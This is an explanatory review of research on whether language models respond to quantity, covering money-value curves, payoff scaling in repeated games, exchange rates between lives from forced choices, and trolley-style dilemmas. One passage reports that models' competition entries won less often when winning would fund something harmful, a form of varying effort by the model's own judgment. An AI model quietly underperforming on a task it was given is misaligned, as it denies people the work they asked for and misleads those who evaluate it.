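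The list also changes the format of the answer, because the model writes all its ratings at once. The condition with earlier ratings in view is a better test of comparison, since the model still rates one sum at a time. Average exponents rose there too, to between 0.34 and 0.56 in the gambling task, but runs of the same model differed widely. In some runs the ratings were almost proportional to the sum, while in others they jumped to a high level at a small sum and stayed there. The runs may have diverged because the model's first few ratings remain in view for the rest of the run.

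### Could the rating scale explain it?

Some of the flattening may come from the scale's upper limit. Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale, so it could not rate a larger win any higher. GPT-4o mini's fitted rating for winning 20p is already about 46.

Marks and Vollberg acknowledge the problem but did not test a wider scale. They point out that a symmetrical scale would not make gains rate higher than losses, and that the flat ratings appeared in both the gambling and the share-price tasks. These defences are weak because the scale could flatten the ratings while something else raises the ratings for gains, and because both tasks used the same scale.

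The losses in the first table are better evidence. No model's fitted rating for losing £12 is below −35, so every model could have rated large losses more severely, yet the exponents for losses were about as low as those for gains. For gains, Claude Sonnet 4.5's fitted ratings are about 24 for winning 20p and 27 for winning £12. Both are in the middle of the positive half of the scale, so the upper limit can't explain why they are so close.

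However, the scale could also matter because the prompt doesn't specify what sum deserves a 50. If 50 means the happiness of winning £1 million, proportional ratings for all 20 sums would round to zero. Someone who sees only "£12" has to guess what range of sums the scale covers, and could reasonably compress the scale to fit everything from pennies to fortunes. Someone who sees a list doesn't have to guess, because they can see that the sums stop at £12. Marks and Vollberg note that people who rate a set of items tend to spread their ratings over the range in front of them, as the psychologist Parducci proposed in 1965. If Kimi K2.5 did the same, the scale shaped its exponent of 0.96 as much as its exponent of 0.20.

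### Choices between gambles

The models also chose between gambles and sure sums, and most models' choices depended closely on the amounts. The expected value of a gamble is its average outcome, weighted by probability, so an even chance of £10 or nothing has an expected value of £5. With each choice in a separate prompt, five of the nine models (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 nano) gambled at least 94 per cent of the time when the gamble's expected value was above the sure sum, and at most 10 per cent when it was below.

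These choices are incompatible with the same models' isolated ratings. GPT-5 nano's exponent for gains was 0.16. With that exponent, an even chance of £10 is worth the same as a sure 13p (£10 × 0.5^(1/0.16)), and an even chance of £12, the largest prize, is worth 16p. The smallest sure sum in the experiment was 20p, so GPT-5 nano would have refused every gamble between a win and nothing if it had chosen by its ratings. Instead, it took 99.9 per cent of the gambles with the higher expected value.

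Some choices don't help determine the shape of the curve, though. In a third of the gambling trials, the model could either take £0 or accept an even chance of winning one sum or losing another. Such a gamble has a positive expected value whenever the win is larger than the loss, and any rising curve that treats gains and losses alike favours the gamble in the same cases, however flat the curve is. All the choices in the share-price task were of this kind. In most conditions of that task, both models followed expected value almost perfectly, which is evidence that they chose consistently but not that their valuations were proportional to the amount.

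The other four models were less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 84 per cent of the favourable gambles and 11 per cent of the unfavourable ones, and Llama 3.1 70B took 73 and 21 per cent. GPT-4o mini accepted more than half of the unfavourable gambles, while Llama 4 Maverick rarely gambled. When the two options had equal expected values, most models preferred the sure sum. This suggests some curvature in their choices, but much less than in their ratings.

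A model can solve these problems with arithmetic, without estimating how a win would feel. Marks and Vollberg tested whether a model's own ratings explained its choices better than the sums of money did, and found no robust evidence that they did. Showing a model its earlier answers didn't always help. With its history in the prompt, Kimi K2.5 gave more proportional ratings, but it accepted only 74 per cent of favourable gambles, down from 94 per cent when it saw each one alone, and 26 per cent of unfavourable ones, up from 10 per cent.

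At least these two models have no single value curve for money that holds however the researcher asks. GPT-5 nano's exponent for the same gains is 0.16, 0.34 or 0.98, depending on what else is in the prompt, and there is no clear reason to treat any of these as the true one. The GPT-3.5 test, in which suggested spending kept growing only when all the questions shared a chat, may be an early example of the same effect. A model may therefore choose well between small and large amounts but judge them poorly when they arrive one at a time, giving them nearly the same rating.

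### Larger payoffs in a repeated game

In some tasks, a model should ignore a change in the size of the numbers. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Two copies of the same model played ten rounds and tried to keep their penalties low. Each received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the other player 10.

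Han and colleagues multiplied all these penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. In standard game theory this is only a change of units, so it should not affect play. Nor should it affect a player whose valuations follow a power curve of any exponent, because multiplying every penalty by 10 multiplies every value by 10^ρ and doesn't change how the options compare. So both proportional valuation and a flatter power curve predict no change in cooperation.

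Yet cooperation changed with the size of the penalties in all five models, over 10,000 games. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27 per cent of its decisions at one scale and 91 per cent at another. The range was 44 to 68 per cent for GPT-5.4 Nano, 68 to 87 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 40 to 49 for Qwen3-235B and 37 to 45 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Grok and GPT cooperated more as the penalties grew from the smallest values, while Qwen3 cooperated slightly less. Averaging over the models hides much of this variation because their curves partly cancel out.

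Most of the change happened at or below the original scale, where many penalties are decimals such as 0.02 and 0.06. The models may process decimals differently from whole numbers, but Han and colleagues list three other possible causes. The story and the instructions stay the same when the penalties change, each company trains its models differently, and the models may have learned a distorted version of how people react to high stakes. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

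The effect of scale on cooperation also depended on the language of the prompt. Within each model, the range of cooperation over the ten scales was about twice as wide in the most sensitive of the five languages as in the least sensitive. English was the most sensitive for four of the five models. The Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but mistakenly told the model to maximise a reward, which could explain part of the difference between languages. The mistake is the same at every scale, so it does not undermine the finding that scale matters within each language.

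Scale also changed the effect of a one-line persona. When no penalty was larger than 1, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated 46 percentage points less often if the prompt called it cooperative than if the prompt called it selfish. At the larger scales, the cooperative persona raised cooperation by 22 points. A scope experiment that runs from small decimals to large whole numbers may therefore measure a reaction to how the numbers are written as well as to the quantity. The same may be true of Marks and Vollberg's experiment, where the sums start at £0.20.

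### Waiting, clean water and years of life

Choice experiments on things other than money show some response to quantity, but not always a smooth one. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) asked six models, all now old, to act as a user's assistant and accept or refuse money for an inconvenience. It varied the inconvenience (a longer wait, a longer walk, a delayed meal or a stronger electric shock) and the payment, from €0.10 to €1,000. For most models and inconveniences, a sharp boundary separated the offers the model refused from those it accepted.

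Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash both accepted about €1 for a wait of up to five hours. Llama's price for a one-hour wait was €0.96, so it barely rose when the wait became five times as long, an elasticity close to 0. Gemini's price for one hour was only €0.20, so it rose about fivefold, an elasticity of roughly 1. Both elasticities are rough because the five-hour price is approximate. Gemini's valuation of the user's time was therefore very low but about proportional to the length of the wait, whereas Llama seems to have accepted anything from about €1 upwards. Llama's price for an hour was also the same whether the appointment was with a doctor, a lawyer or a hairdresser.

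The payment models required for pain jumped at a threshold instead of rising gradually. Llama and DeepSeek V3 accepted about €1 for any shock below roughly two thirds of the most the user could tolerate. Larger payments didn't always make an offer more attractive. Some models tended to refuse offers of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000. Most also turned down or undervalued money offered for no inconvenience, such as a wait of zero minutes. When Cedro and colleagues asked why, the models often replied that the offer was suspicious.

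The water-quality survey is a clearer test because it varied how much the water would improve as well as the area. One policy brought all the water up to at least the third-best of six quality levels. Another brought it up to at least the second-best, which includes all the first policy's improvements and more. Across all six models, Alexander and Kling found only one case in which the better policy received a lower value, and the difference was within the margin of error.

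The better policy raised Claude Sonnet 5's valuation for the family's own watershed by 48 per cent, from $1,220 to $1,808 a year. It raised the average among people in the original survey by 127 per cent, from $217 to $492. GPT-5.6 Terra's valuation rose even more, from $1,184 to above $3,000, the highest tax on offer. For a distant watershed, the increases were 34 per cent for Sonnet 5 and 48 per cent for Terra, much smaller than the 137 per cent among people. Quality levels are ranks rather than amounts, so these figures don't give an elasticity. But both models responded more to a better clean-up than to a 25-fold increase in its area, which had raised their valuations by only about 27 per cent.

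Length of life also affects a model's choices. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.4 and about 2,900 Americans the same pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. Age at death ranged from 60 to 90, and household income varied by up to a third up or down. Like people, GPT-5.4 favoured longer and richer lives. When it answered directly, it gave longevity about 45 per cent more weight relative to income than people did, but this difference was within the margin of error. When it reasoned first, it gave longevity about 2.3 times the human weight, a significant difference.

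Abdel Haq and colleagues assumed that the value of a life rises with the logarithm of its length, and did not compare this with other curves. Ages from 60 to 90 would be a poor test of the assumption, because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over that range. The value of a 75-year life would be 55 per cent of the way from that of a 60-year life to that of a 90-year life on a logarithmic curve, and 50 per cent on a straight line.

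## Do forced choices show a logarithmic value of lives?

Abdel Haq and colleagues assumed that value follows the logarithm of quantity. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, instead estimated the curve from models' choices and found that a logarithm often fit very well. Their best-known result, calculated from such curves, is that OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to treat one Japanese life as worth about ten American lives. This ratio depends on which nationality the model's choices favor and on how strongly those choices respond to the number of lives, so scope insensitivity can inflate it.

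### From single choices to a curve

Each outcome in the experiment is a short statement that combines a number with a group, such as 600 Christians being saved from terminal illness. The prompt presents two outcomes as observations about the state of the world, and the model must answer only "A" or "B" to indicate which implied state it would prefer. It answers each question ten times with the outcomes in each order, and the raw data is the share of the 20 answers that favour each outcome.

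Comparing every pair would take many queries, so in their main experiments, which used 500 outcomes of all kinds, Mazeika and colleagues had models compare only 8,965 of the roughly 125,000 possible pairs. They chose the first pairs at random, then mostly picked pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value and had so far appeared in few comparisons.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a bell-shaped range of utilities instead of a single number. The range for outcome x has a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). A choice works as if the language model drew one utility at random for each outcome and picked the outcome with the higher draw. The probability that it picks x over y is then

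P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If both variances are 1, a gap of 0.5 between the means predicts that the model will pick the better outcome 64 per cent of the time. A gap of 1 predicts 76 per cent, and a gap of 3 predicts 98 per cent. The fitting program adjusts the means and variances until the predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible.

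This describes the choices well. On the 500 mixed outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a national carbon tax, GPT-4o's fitted utilities predicted 92.0 per cent of its preferences on pairs not used in the fitting. The figure was 50.3 per cent for a simulated model that answered at random.

The last step is to take the mean utilities for one group, such as Americans, and fit a curve through them:

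U(N) = a·ln(N) + b.

Here a is the slope and b is the utility of saving one person, because ln(1) is 0. Each tenfold increase in the number of people adds about 2.3a to the utility.

Mazeika and colleagues show close fits for GPT-4o in an experiment on the wellbeing of named individuals, but they left out any individual or group for which the mean squared error was above 0.05. The lead author later confirmed this in an online discussion and called the remaining fits surprisingly good. An error of 0.05 means that the curve typically misses by about 0.22, which is small when utilities run from about −3 to 3.

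However, because of the exclusions, the published results can't show how common the logarithmic shape is. The threshold also doesn't remove groups whose utility barely changes with the number, because an almost flat line can easily stay within 0.22 of its points. Those groups give the least reliable exchange rates. Even a good fit doesn't show that the curve is logarithmic, since a power curve with a low exponent would look much the same.

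### From the curve to an exchange rate

An exchange rate is the number of lives in one group that a model treats as worth one life in another. It follows from the point at which two curves give the same utility. If N₁ lives in group 1 are worth N₂ lives in group 2, then

a₁·ln(N₁) + b₁ = a₂·ln(N₂) + b₂.

When both groups have the same slope a, this simplifies to

N₂/N₁ = exp((b₁ − b₂)/a) = exp(Δb/a),

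so the rate is the same whether one life is at stake or a million.

If the two groups have different slopes, the exchange rate between them depends on the number of lives. Suppose the slopes are 0.8 for group 1 and 1 for group 2, and one life in group 1 is worth ten in group 2. The equation then gives N₂ = 10·N₁^0.8. Ten lives in group 1 are worth about 63 in group 2, a rate of 6.3 to 1, and a thousand are worth about 2,500, a rate of 2.5 to 1. For equal numbers above 100,000 lives in each group, the model would favour group 2. If the slopes are swapped, the rate rises with the number of lives, to about 18 to 1 for ten lives and 56 to 1 for a thousand.

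The slope affects the exchange rate even when it is the same for both groups. The table shows this for a fixed gap of Δb = 0.5. With variances of 1, this gap means the model picks one person from the favoured group over one from the other group 64 per cent of the time. These figures are derived from the formula, not measured in any model.

| Slope a | Utility added by ten times as many lives | Exchange rate, exp(0.5/a) |
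|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 148 to 1 |

The preference between the groups is equally mild in every row. The less the model's choices respond to the number of lives, the more lives it takes to outweigh that preference, and a model that ignored the number would have no finite exchange rate. An extreme exchange rate can therefore reflect scope insensitivity as much as prejudice.

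If the slopes are equal, the published rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life means that Δb is 2.3 times a, so switching the nationality from American to Japanese raises the utility as much as saving ten times as many people. The ratio alone doesn't show whether GPT-4o strongly prefers one nationality or responds only weakly to numbers. The same caution applies to the rate of roughly ten Christian lives to one atheist life that Mazeika and colleagues also report.

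### More lives almost always rank higher

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, June 2026) repeated the forced choices with seven newer models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The outcomes were numbers of people of different religions or nationalities saved from death, numbers of animals saved and, separately, a list of government policies. The fitted utilities again predicted held-out choices well, with an average accuracy of 94.4 per cent.

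For each religion, country and species, Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether utility rose with the number saved. They used the Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The mean over all seven models was 0.9998, and the lowest average for any model and type of outcome was 0.9979. In these questions, the models hardly ever ranked saving fewer members of a group above saving more.

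In Raiyan's donation experiment, gifts fell as the number of hungry children grew. Two differences in design help explain the contrast with the forced choices. The forced-choice outcomes state how many people are saved rather than how many need help, and a model that sees both options together can pick the larger number.

A correct order also doesn't show how much more a model values saving more people. A model could value saving 1,000 people a thousand times as much as saving one, four times as much, or only one per cent more. In each case, the Spearman correlation would be exactly 1 as long as the value always rose with the number. Like the scope tests that Carson counted, the result rules out complete neglect of the number but is compatible with any rising curve, however flat.

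The fitted utilities are more informative about the slope. Zhou and Ackerman list each model's highest and lowest outcomes, which allows rough calculations. For DeepSeek V3.2, saving one Christian has a utility of −2.57 and saving 1,000 has a utility of 2.49, which gives a slope of about 0.73. Saving one Hindu has a utility of −2.87, which is 0.30 lower than saving one Christian. At that slope, the gap corresponds to about 1.5 Hindu lives for one Christian life. The exchange rate stays close to 1 because the number of people matters far more here than their religion.

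The same method becomes unreliable when the slope is low and the groups' utilities are far apart. For Qwen3.6 Plus, the utilities of saving one, two and sixty cockroaches are −2.49, −2.13 and −1.94, and the utility of saving one human is 2.15. A logarithmic curve through the values for one and sixty cockroaches has a slope of 0.13, which implies that one human is worth about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) cockroaches, a huge extrapolation from choices about a few dozen.

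These three values don't fit a logarithmic curve very well, either. Doubling the number from one to two adds 0.36, and the next thirtyfold increase adds only 0.19. On a logarithmic curve, the thirtyfold increase would add about five times as much as the doubling. Three points from one model are weak evidence against a logarithmic curve, but they show how a ranking can be perfectly ordered without being logarithmic.

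### Does the curve measure value?

The curvature of a utility function based only on the order of preferences has no meaning, because any change to the numbers that keeps their order represents the same preferences equally well. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that such utilities are unique only up to these order-preserving changes, called monotonic transformations.

For the logarithmic curve, one such change is especially revealing. Suppose that every group has the curve U(N) = a·ln(N) + b with the same slope, and replace U with V = exp(U/a). The order of the outcomes stays the same, but the new function is

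V(N) = e^(b/a)·N,

which is proportional to the number of lives. Each life in a group now has a constant weight of e^(b/a), and the exchange rate is the ratio of two such weights. So a model with logarithmic utilities ranks outcomes exactly as a model would if it counted every additional life in full but gave a Japanese life ten times the weight of an American one. Choices between certain outcomes can't separate the two unless they contain noise.

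The best reply is that the Thurstonian model uses how often a language model picks each outcome, not just which one it picks more often, and this does fix the distances between utilities. The lead author also pointed out that nothing in the method forces those distances to follow a logarithm. The Thurstonian model estimates each outcome's utility separately, and the curve is fitted afterwards.

But these distances measure how reliably the model tells two outcomes apart, which need not match how much more it values one of them. Suppose a model values every life equally but sometimes misjudges which number is larger, with errors that depend on the ratio between the numbers. It then confuses 500 with 600 about as often as 5 with 6. If the variances are equal, the fitted utility gap between N and M can depend only on N/M. The only smooth curve with that property is a logarithm, so the fitted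 curve would be logarithmic even though the model values every life equally.

No one seems to have tested whether this causes the curve. If it does, the pattern would match the one in the psychophysics of sensation, but it would describe how models compare numbers rather than how much they value lives.

If a model picks the larger number every time, without such errors, its answers to those questions show only that the gap is large. The spacing must then come from comparisons with other groups or goods, and partly from the details of the fitting procedure.

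Forced choices can also depend on the order of the options. GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever option came first. When the sum was $1,000 or $10,000, it chose according to the content. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. In support, they found that averaging the two orders made the fitted utilities predict choices much better across a wide range of models.

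That is good evidence that position bias doesn't make the preferences meaningless. But it also suggests that many of the averaged answers are close to 50 or 100 per cent. Such answers show roughly where indifference ends, but little about the size of larger or smaller gaps.

A critic who reran the experiments with the released code found obvious mistakes in the fitted order, such as $600,000 ranking above $800,000. The critic suspected that noise in the fitting, rather than a real preference, caused them, and proposed building the logarithmic curve, or at least the correct order, into the first step. The lead author replied that comparing every pair often puts the sums of money in the right order, and that imposing a curve from the start would prevent anyone from checking whether the utilities follow it. Both points seem right. The near-perfect order in Zhou and Ackerman's replication suggests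 that the method does not generally produce such mistakes.

Gambles would be better evidence of curvature, because the utility of a gamble should equal the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability. Mazeika and colleagues found that this holds more closely for more capable models. But their example gamble is over money, and the result doesn't show that a model's utility for lives is logarithmic.

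### A rescue or a piece of news?

The same critic argued that the models may not interpret the question in the way the exchange rates require. The prompt tells the model to choose which observation implies a better state of the world, but doesn't state that the people in the other option will die. A model could interpret this as a question about which piece of news is better.

News of a rescue also carries other information. The critic compared someone being saved from malaria in Nigeria with someone being saved from it in the United States. Because malaria is rare in the United States, the news from there may point to an outbreak, whereas in Nigeria, where malaria is common, it is simply good news. Someone could therefore prefer the Nigerian news without valuing a Nigerian life more highly.

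This affects numbers as well as nationalities. News that 1,000 people have been saved from an illness also implies that at least 1,000 people had it. If a model's choices reflect this, a larger rescue counts as partly bad news, which could flatten the curve of value against the number of lives saved.

The lead author confirmed that the prompts were meant to compare states of the world against an assumed baseline, but thought the objection mattered little here, because people everywhere die of terminal illnesses and learning that some people in a country have one adds almost no information. The team had also tried adding that the people would otherwise die, which hardly changed the size of the utilities. The critic replied that malaria was only an extreme case of a general problem, and that the published chart appeared to come from the version without that addition. Mazeika and colleagues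 later listed the lack of a shared baseline as a limitation of the study, but reported that it caused little distortion in practice.

The critic's strongest evidence came from rewording the prompt so that each option stated both who would be saved and who would die. For example, the model might choose between saving 600 Christians while 500 Muslims die and saving 500 Muslims while 600 Christians die. The table compares GPT-4o's exchange rates under the original and revised wordings, both from the critic's own runs.

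| Exchange rate | Original wording | Both results stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The favoured groups stayed the same, but every ratio moved closer to 1. If the slopes are equal, the American figures imply that Δb/a fell from about 1.8 to 0.5. The rewording may have weakened GPT-4o's preference between nationalities, made it respond more strongly to the number of lives, or both. The ratios can't distinguish these explanations, and only the second would be a change in sensitivity to scope.

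The lead author replied that stating both results describes different states of the world, so the utilities should not be identical. He agreed that the models have no single utility function and added that exchange rates move much closer to 1 when a model reasons before answering. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it makes it harder to say that GPT-4o puts a single value on an American life.

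Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their results depended on how the questions were presented. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software logs. The utilities from the different versions were highly correlated, which supports the overall ranking but gives much less support to the exchange rates, because the formula magnifies small shifts. If the slope is 0.25, a change of 0.25 in Δb multiplies the rate by 2.7 but barely affects a correlation calculated over hundreds of outcomes with utilities from −3 to 3.

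Another critic objected to the claim that GPT-4o is "willing to trade off" lives at these rates. Most readers would take this to mean that the model would recommend sacrificing nearly ten Americans for one Japanese person in a war, apply a multiplier of ten when comparing charities, or accept ten times as many workplace deaths among American employees. Researchers could test such claims by placing a model in simulated situations and varying the nationalities, which the forced choices don't do.

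The lead author replied that behavioural economists often use forced choices, and that hypothetical preferences matter in themselves. For example, someone who says they hate the people of a country is worrying even without evidence that they would harm anyone. This argument justifies studying the preferences, but not treating the exchange rates as predictions of what a model would do.

### Do high-ranked outcomes motivate a model?

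Some evidence suggests that the fitted utilities also predict models' answers to other kinds of questions. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. However, these answers are still stated preferences about hypothetical events.

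Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the preferences affect the quality of a model's work. Their seven models wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated passages from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking for one entry and from the bottom third for the other. Three other language models then judged which entry was better, without knowing the promised outcomes.

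The entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that did not end in a tie (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), where chance would give 50 per cent. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant advantage, and larger gaps in utility did not reliably lead to more wins. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no clear difference.

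The models could do better. When Zhou and Ackerman kept the stakes the same but urged the model to make a great effort, the entries won 76.8 per cent of the time. When winning would fund something harmful, the entries won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries written with no stated outcome. So the models responded to some consequences, but not to the differences that the forced choices had measured.

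The models consistently preferred to save more people, but even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not lead them to write better essays than they did with nothing at stake. The preference might still affect other behaviour. Writing a better essay is an indirect way to help people, and a model that works equally hard for every cause might still favour the larger group when allocating aid. The judges also declared a tie in more than half of the comparisons, and the confidence interval does not rule out a small effect on essay quality.

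## Do the numbers matter when some must be sacrificed to save others?

Zhou and Ackerman's outcomes described only rescues, and the models almost always ranked the larger rescue higher. In a sacrificial dilemma, saving the larger group means killing the smaller one. The best-known example is the trolley problem, where pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man into its path.

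A model that refuses to push the man may be ignoring the number of lives, or it may value five lives five times as much as one and still reject the act, as many people and some philosophers do. If it also refuses when 500 lives are at stake, we still can't tell which explanation is right. Suppose the chance of acting depends on v(N) − c, where v(N) is the value of saving N people and c is the model's aversion to the act. If c is large enough, the chance stays near zero at every N tested, even if v(N) is proportional to N.

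Dilemmas with unavoidable harm largely remove this problem. If a car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two groups, people die either way, so the choice depends more directly on how many are in each group.

### One life for five

Models can give opposite answers to dilemmas with the same numbers. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested ten small and medium-sized models on 90 dilemmas, four of which offered the same trade of one life for five. In the trolley problem, all ten models pulled the lever in more than 90 per cent of runs. But in more than half of runs, nine of them declined to push a man into the trolley's path, even when the prompt told them to put minimising human harm first. They were even less willing to throw someone out of a lifeboat or kill a patient for organs.

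Singh and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as inaction, but this probably explains little of the difference, because nine of the ten models refused fewer than 2.6 per cent of prompts. The models may also have learned the usual answers to these famous dilemmas, which would make their choices depend more on the act required than on the numbers sacrificed and saved.

Singh and colleagues also argue that models follow prohibitions more reliably than instructions to minimise harm. The evidence for this is weaker. Models scored higher when the prompt ranked avoiding direct harm first, but Singh and colleagues warn that scores under different rankings aren't comparable. A model can also obey a ban on direct harm by doing nothing, without comparing any numbers.

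Wording also has a large effect. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, put the trolley and footbridge dilemmas to four OpenAI models, 100 times for each wording. One prompt only named the dilemma and asked whether the user should act, while another described the scene. The table gives the percentage of answers in favour of sacrificing one person to save five.

| Model | Trolley, named | Trolley, described | Footbridge, named | Footbridge, described |
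|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 5 | 43 |

GPT-4o's 14 per cent for pulling the lever is low mostly because it refused or gave no clear answer in 69 per cent of its replies to that prompt. When the prompt named the footbridge dilemma, o3-mini refused to answer 86 per cent of the time and o3 55 per cent. GPT-4o did answer the footbridge question, and almost always said no.

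Even a model that consistently answers yes may not be counting lives. When Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no" in the trolley problem, GPT-4o mini kept saying yes, although this now meant the opposite. In the footbridge problem, it almost never endorsed the push under one wording, but did so 92 per cent of the time when asked whether pushing is "morally permissible".

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) helps explain how a model can endorse promoting the total good and still refuse such trades. It tested 15 models from 2023 and 2024 on a psychological questionnaire that measures two attitudes separately. Impartial beneficence is support for promoting everyone's welfare equally, even when it requires personal sacrifice. Instrumental harm is willingness to hurt some people for a greater good. On a scale from 1 to 7, ordinary people averaged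 3.65 for beneficence and 3.31 for harm.

Eleven models gave consistent answers about instrumental harm, and nine of them rejected it significantly more strongly than people did. GPT-4 averaged 2.04 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 1.53. Marraffini and colleagues also found that most models, mainly the smaller ones, endorsed impartial beneficence more than people did. GPT-4 scored 3.64, almost the same as people, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus scored lower. The questionnaire doesn't vary the number of people who benefit, so it can't show whether models would accept instrumental harm if it helped more people.

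### Changing the ratio of lives saved to lives lost

In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models that accept both images and text. The nine dilemmas included the trolley problem and a choice about vaccine policy. The researchers varied the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed across seven values, from 1:10 to 10:1. They also varied whether the model had to use direct force, whether it harmed someone as a means to an end, and whether it benefited from acting.

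Each model received the dilemmas in three formats and could answer only yes or no. The text format was a short description. The image format was a picture of the scene with the dilemma written on it. In the caption format, the model first described the picture and copied out its text, then answered based on what it had written.

With text, Llama 3.2 90B chose to act in about 10 per cent of cases when ten people would die for each one saved, and in about 60 per cent when ten would be saved for each one who died. With images, it acted in 30 to 35 per cent of cases at every ratio. For most models, captions gave much the same results as text, so the extra detail in the scene doesn't explain the difference between text and images.

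Yang and colleagues measured sensitivity with a regression that predicts how often a model acts from what they call net benefit. They show the slopes only as box plots, but the endpoints of Llama's curves imply a slope of roughly 0.03 per unit of net benefit for text and at most 0.003 for images. The slopes for Qwen3-VL 8B and GPT-4o mini were also positive with text and captions but close to zero with images. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash's slope stayed high in all three formats.

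LLaVA 1.6 34B's slope was near zero throughout. It acted in about 10 per cent of cases with text and almost 100 per cent with images, whatever the ratio. It may have been sensitive to the numbers with text but still rejected nearly every sacrifice. The image results are much stronger evidence that it was insensitive to them, because it was willing to act even when that killed ten times as many people as it saved.

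Misreading the pictures is unlikely to be the main cause. When Yang and colleagues asked the models to copy out the written dilemmas, the copies were at least 95 per cent similar to the originals. In another trolley experiment, which also varied the characters' race, gender and profession, images seem to have made the characters matter more and the numbers matter less. The numbers accounted for about 22 per cent of the influence on Qwen3-VL 8B's choices with captions but less than 5 per cent with images, while the characters' share rose from 58 to 95 per cent.

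The term "net benefit" is misleading, because Yang and colleagues reduced each ratio to its simplest form before subtracting the deaths from the lives saved. A dilemma with 70 people against seven therefore has a net benefit of 9, the same as one with ten against one, although the actual difference is 63 lives. This means the slope measures sensitivity to the ratio, not to the absolute number of lives.

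A steep slope also doesn't show that a model's choices depend on how much larger one group is. If the seven ratios have equal weight, the highest possible slope is about 0.07. A model would reach it by always saving the larger group, whether the ratio was 2:1 or 10:1.

### Which group should a driverless car spare?

The Moral Machine, an online survey, asked people which of two groups a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail, and collected almost 40 million choices. The groups differed in features such as their size and their members' age and species. Researchers summarise each feature by how much it changes the chance of being spared, averaged over the other features. For group size, an effect of 0.6 means that people spared the larger group about 80 per cent of the time and the smaller group 20 per cent.

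*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists effects for 130 countries, and in all of them people lean towards sparing the larger group. The effect is weakest in Japan, at 0.374, which means people there spare the larger group about 69 per cent of the time.

The most detailed comparison with language models, now mainly of historical interest, is *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), which compared 52 models with a human effect of 0.6 to 0.7. GPT-4's effect was above 0.9, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was above 0.8, most GPT-4o versions were at about 0.7, and Gemini models ranged from 0.4 to 0.8. A few models favoured the smaller group, including PaLM 2 at −0.3 and the two smallest Gemma 2 models at −0.4.

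The comparison with people may not be exact. In Takemoto's first study, *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023), the figure for models averaged the effects of different numbers of extra characters, while the human figure was for four. If people's preference grows with the number of extra characters, this mismatch makes people look closer to the strongest models than they are.

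An effect above 0.9 also means that a model spares the larger group more than 95 per cent of the time on average, so its response to four extra lives cannot be much stronger than its response to one.

The data had a more serious flaw. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that in Takemoto's scenarios, answering "Case 1" spared the larger group three times as often as the smaller one. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore show a group-size effect of about 0.5 regardless of the scenarios' content, and one that always answered "Case 2" would show about −0.5. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto generated their scenarios by the same method, so some of the apparent preferences for smaller groups may reflect a tendency to choose "Case 2".

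Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and then made small changes to the prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed. A model that chose at random would change about half its answers.

| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" | 53 | 38 | 36 | 20 |
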